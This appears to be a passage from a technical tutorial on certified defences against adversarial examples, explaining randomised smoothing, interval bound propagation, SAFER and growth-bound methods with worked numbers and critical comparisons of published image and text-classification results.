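The proof starts from the fact that changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The winning class is safe as long as more than half of the moved cloud still receives its label. Since f could have decision boundaries of any shape, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst shape that is consistent with p. It turns out to be a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. With this boundary, the winning class's share after the change is

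Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

and it stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). The argument uses no fact about f except p, so it works for a network of any size or design. It also shows that nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because f might really have this worst boundary.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.95, the radius is 0.25 × 1.645, or 0.41. At worst, a change of length 0.2 would lower the winning share from 95% to 80%, and a change of length 0.41 would lower it to 50%.

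This certificate does not cover the usual CIFAR-10 budget, which lets every pixel value change by up to 8/255. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so changing all of them by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or 1.74, more than four times the certified radius. If every value changes by the same amount, the certificate covers changes of only 1.9 brightness levels. To reach 1.74 with the same noise, f would have to misclassify fewer than two in a trillion noisy copies. With σ = 1, classifying 96% of the copies correctly would be enough, but typical noise would then be as large as the whole range from black to white.

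### The cost of estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a value that p almost certainly exceeds. The certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Computing it took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image.

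The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if f gives all 100,000 copies the same label, we can conclude only that p is at least 99.993%, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. In the example with σ = 0.25, the cap is 0.95, so no picture could be certified against changes of length 1.74.

Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph. The classifier abstains if the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker could make it abstain by changing an image so that the vote is nearly tied. The certificate guarantees that the same class wins within the radius, but the margin may still be too narrow for the classifier to answer.

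### Certified accuracy on photographs

An ordinary network is a poor choice for f, because heavily noisy photographs look nothing like its training images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs and tested the smoothed classifier on 500 others. The last column converts each radius into the largest equal change to all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 photograph:

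| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Equal change per value, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 2.0 |

More noise allows a larger radius but destroys detail, so accuracy on unaltered images falls. Changing every pixel value by one brightness level, about the size of the panda perturbation, produces a change of length 1.5. With σ = 0.5, the classifier's answer provably stays the same under every change of that length for between 19% and 37% of photographs.

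These early results are from 2019, when smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet photographs, and are not the current record. They are also hard to compare with accuracy under attack. The best classifier that Reznik and colleagues studied scored 62.3% under AutoAttack when each value could change by up to 4 levels. Changing every value by 4 levels gives an ℓ2 length of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. The difference between 62.3% and 12% therefore reflects both how conservative the proof is and the different set of allowed changes.

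### Boxes around synonym sets

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10³¹ allowed versions per IMDB film review, and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

A linear classifier can be certified without checking every text. Its score is a sum with one term per word, so adding the lowest term at each position gives the lowest possible score. For a text of ten words with five options each, this means checking 50 word scores instead of 9.8 million texts. In the toy film review, the lowest terms come from "quaint" (−0.1), "crafty" (−0.5) and "slow" (−0.6), for a total of −1.2. The total is negative, so the review gets no certificate, and in a linear model the same calculation also gives the adversarial example. If "crafty" were not on the list, the lowest total would be +0.2, which would prove that the answer is "positive" for every allowed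 text.

Words can interact in a neural network, so Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which other researchers had developed for images. It calculates a range for every number inside the network, one layer at a time. Suppose a word and its two synonyms have these vectors, with two entries each instead of the usual 300:

| Word | First entry | Second entry | Output of 2 × first − second |
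|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| movie | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| picture | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

1. Take the smallest and largest value of each entry. This encloses the three vectors in a box, from 0.2 to 0.4 in one direction and from 0.5 to 0.9 in the other.
2. For each weighted sum in the next layer, combine positive weights with the upper ends of the ranges and negative weights with the lower ends to get the highest possible output. Do the opposite for the lowest. For the sum in the last column, the range is −0.5 to 0.3.
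3. Apply the activation function to both ends. A ReLU turns this range into 0 to 0.3.
4. Continue to the last layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the text has a certificate.

The actual outputs in step 2 never exceed 0.1. The upper limit of 0.3 comes from a corner of the box, (0.4, 0.5), where no word lies. Each layer can widen the ranges further in this way, until the final ranges are too wide to prove anything.

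Jia and colleagues train the network to reduce the slack. They minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the highest loss the ranges permit, and gradually enlarge the boxes from single points to full size. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by 5 points. They also add a layer that learns to rearrange the word vectors so that synonyms fit into tighter boxes. Certified accuracy on their development data never exceeded 52.2% unless the boxes were drawn after this layer.

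The table gives results for the convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Data augmentation means adding four randomly altered copies of each training review:

| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the last network, the true robust accuracy on these reviews is between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a stronger attack could lower the measured accuracy by less than one point. For the network trained with data augmentation, it could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. A certificate is therefore informative mainly for a network trained for certification. Computing the 1,000 certificates took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over 3 hours.

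Training with interval bounds took two to four times as long as ordinary training and lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. In 92% of the cases where the attack fooled the ordinary network, the network had given its original answer with more than 70% confidence. For the network trained with interval bounds, that share was 14%, so the attack mostly succeeded on reviews where the network's confidence was already low.

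Synonym encoding would offer a simpler proof if every word shared a code with all its synonyms. But those synonyms have synonyms of their own, and when Jia and colleagues grouped their vocabulary of 50,000 words this way, 19,122 ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Voting over random substitutions

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) adapted randomised smoothing to words. The method makes many copies of a text, replacing every word in each copy with a random word from a substitution set, then classifies the copies and returns the most frequent label. It needs only the model's labels, so it works without access to the model's parameters or structure.

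The proof depends on how much the substitution sets overlap. Suppose the attacker replaces a word with a synonym, and the two words' substitution sets have 95 of their 100 members in common. Then 95% of the random copies could have arisen from either word. For several words, the overlaps multiply, and no label's share of the votes can change by more than

1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L

where each q is the smallest overlap between a word's set and that of any synonym. With two words at 95% and all others at 100%, the limit is 9.75 points. The leading label could lose that much and the runner-up could gain as much, so the text has a certificate if the lead is more than 19.5 points. With twenty such words, the limit would be 64 points, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough.

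A film review can have hundreds of replaceable words, so most overlaps have to be complete. Ye and colleagues achieve this by linking words through chains of synonyms and giving each word the nearest K words in its chain. If the whole chain has at most K members, all of them share the same set, and swapping one for another has no effect on the vote. The choice of K decides how many chains fit. These are the results for a convolutional network on IMDB:

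| Largest set, K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With very large sets, almost every correct answer has a certificate, but the random substitutions damage the text so much that the classifier often gets it wrong.

With K = 100, BERT reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. In the same study, an ordinary BERT had 91% accuracy on clean text and 20.1% under attack by TextFooler. Results depend heavily on the task. On a collection of Amazon texts, SAFER's certified accuracy with a convolutional network was only 24.9%, though interval bounds did worse, at 14.0%.

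Certified accuracy also depends on the synonym list, so results are comparable only when they cover the same substitutions. Jia and colleagues reported 74.2% on IMDB for their interval method, while Ye and colleagues measured 79.7% for the same method with a different list.

### Limits on how fast the output can change

A third approach limits the network's slope. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define a growth bound matrix M, published in July 2025. Its entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the steepest rate at which output i can change with input j, anywhere in the permitted range. If input j changes by δⱼ, output i can therefore change by at most

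Mᵢ₁|δ₁| + Mᵢ₂|δ₂| + … + Mᵢₙ|δₙ|

For a linear model, the entries of M are the absolute values of the weights, and the formula gives the same worst case that FGSM reaches. For a convolutional network, Bouri and Saoud derive the entries from the largest filter weights. They add the sum of all entries to the training loss, which trains the network to change its output less when the input changes.

The 84.3% that Bouri and Saoud report as "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB is the accuracy under one attack, particle swarm optimisation (PSO), which searches through combinations of substitutions. The same recurrent network scored 76.8% under another attack, PWWS. They don't report the number of reviews for which the formula proves that the label is safe. For the recurrent network, they also compute M only for the last step in each reading direction, which doesn't by itself limit the effect of replacing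 an earlier word.

In June 2026, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, added limits on the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the slope itself changes. With T for these limits, the maximum change in output i becomes

Σ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

For a given network, the new limit cannot be tighter than the old one, because it equals the old limit plus a sum that is never negative, although the paper describes the result as a tighter certificate. Penalising T during training may still produce a smoother network.

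The 2026 figures are again accuracies under attack, and they count only texts that the network had classified correctly beforehand. The 2025 figures come from randomly drawn test texts. Multiplying the new figures by clean accuracy gives a rough comparison on the same basis. Yahoo! Answers is a collection of texts in ten topics:

| Network and test set, under PSO | 2025 method | 2026 method, as reported | 2026 method, share of all texts |
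|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 84.3% | 92.3% | about 73% |
| Recurrent, IMDB | 84.3% | 92.4% | about 82% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! Answers | 67.3% | 90.7% | about 57% |
| Recurrent, Yahoo! Answers | 68.6% | 89.8% | about 60% |

Bouri and colleagues report an improvement of up to 23.4 points, the difference between 90.7% and 67.3%. When the methods are measured on the same basis, the newer one does worse in all four cases. Neither study provides a certified accuracy to compare with SAFER's 87.35% from 2020.

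### How far the proofs reach

BERT is the largest model that received certificates in these experiments. SAFER would be the easiest method to apply to a large language model that classifies text, since commercial services return the labels it needs. But with 1,000 random copies per message, checking 10,000 messages would take 10 million queries. The model would also have to stay accurate on texts in which most words have changed.

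Interval bounds require the model's parameters, and they tend to get looser as the calculation gets longer. Jia and colleagues' recurrent network had a certified accuracy of 63.0%, compared with 74.2% for the convolutional one. They also derived the rules needed for attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different words, and certified 72.4% of SNLI pairs for a small network that uses it. They left open whether the method could give useful bounds for a model that writes text, such as a translation system. Proving that a free-text answer stays the same also requires a definition of "the same answer".

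For all these text methods, the proof covers only substitutions from a list that the defender chose. Bouri and Saoud object that an attacker can use other words. In their comparison on IMDB, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler is 9.5%, slightly below the 10.3% of an undefended BERT. They don't explain why this is so far below 87.35%. TextFooler may have used words outside the certified list, and the test may have averaged logits, as Li and colleagues did when they tested SAFER, instead of counting votes. Either difference would mean that the guarantee didn't cover the test, so the low accuracy wouldn't disprove it.

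These guarantees also do not cover insertions, deletions or paraphrases. If "quaint" is on the list of substitutes for "charming", a proof for "A charming, clever but slow film" also covers "A quaint, clever but slow film". It does not cover "Though slow, the film is charming and clever", which any reader would accept as the same opinion.

The list of allowed substitutions can also be too broad. If it allowed "just" as a replacement for "hardly", a certificate could guarantee the same label for texts that readers would label differently. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with certified classifiers of digit images.
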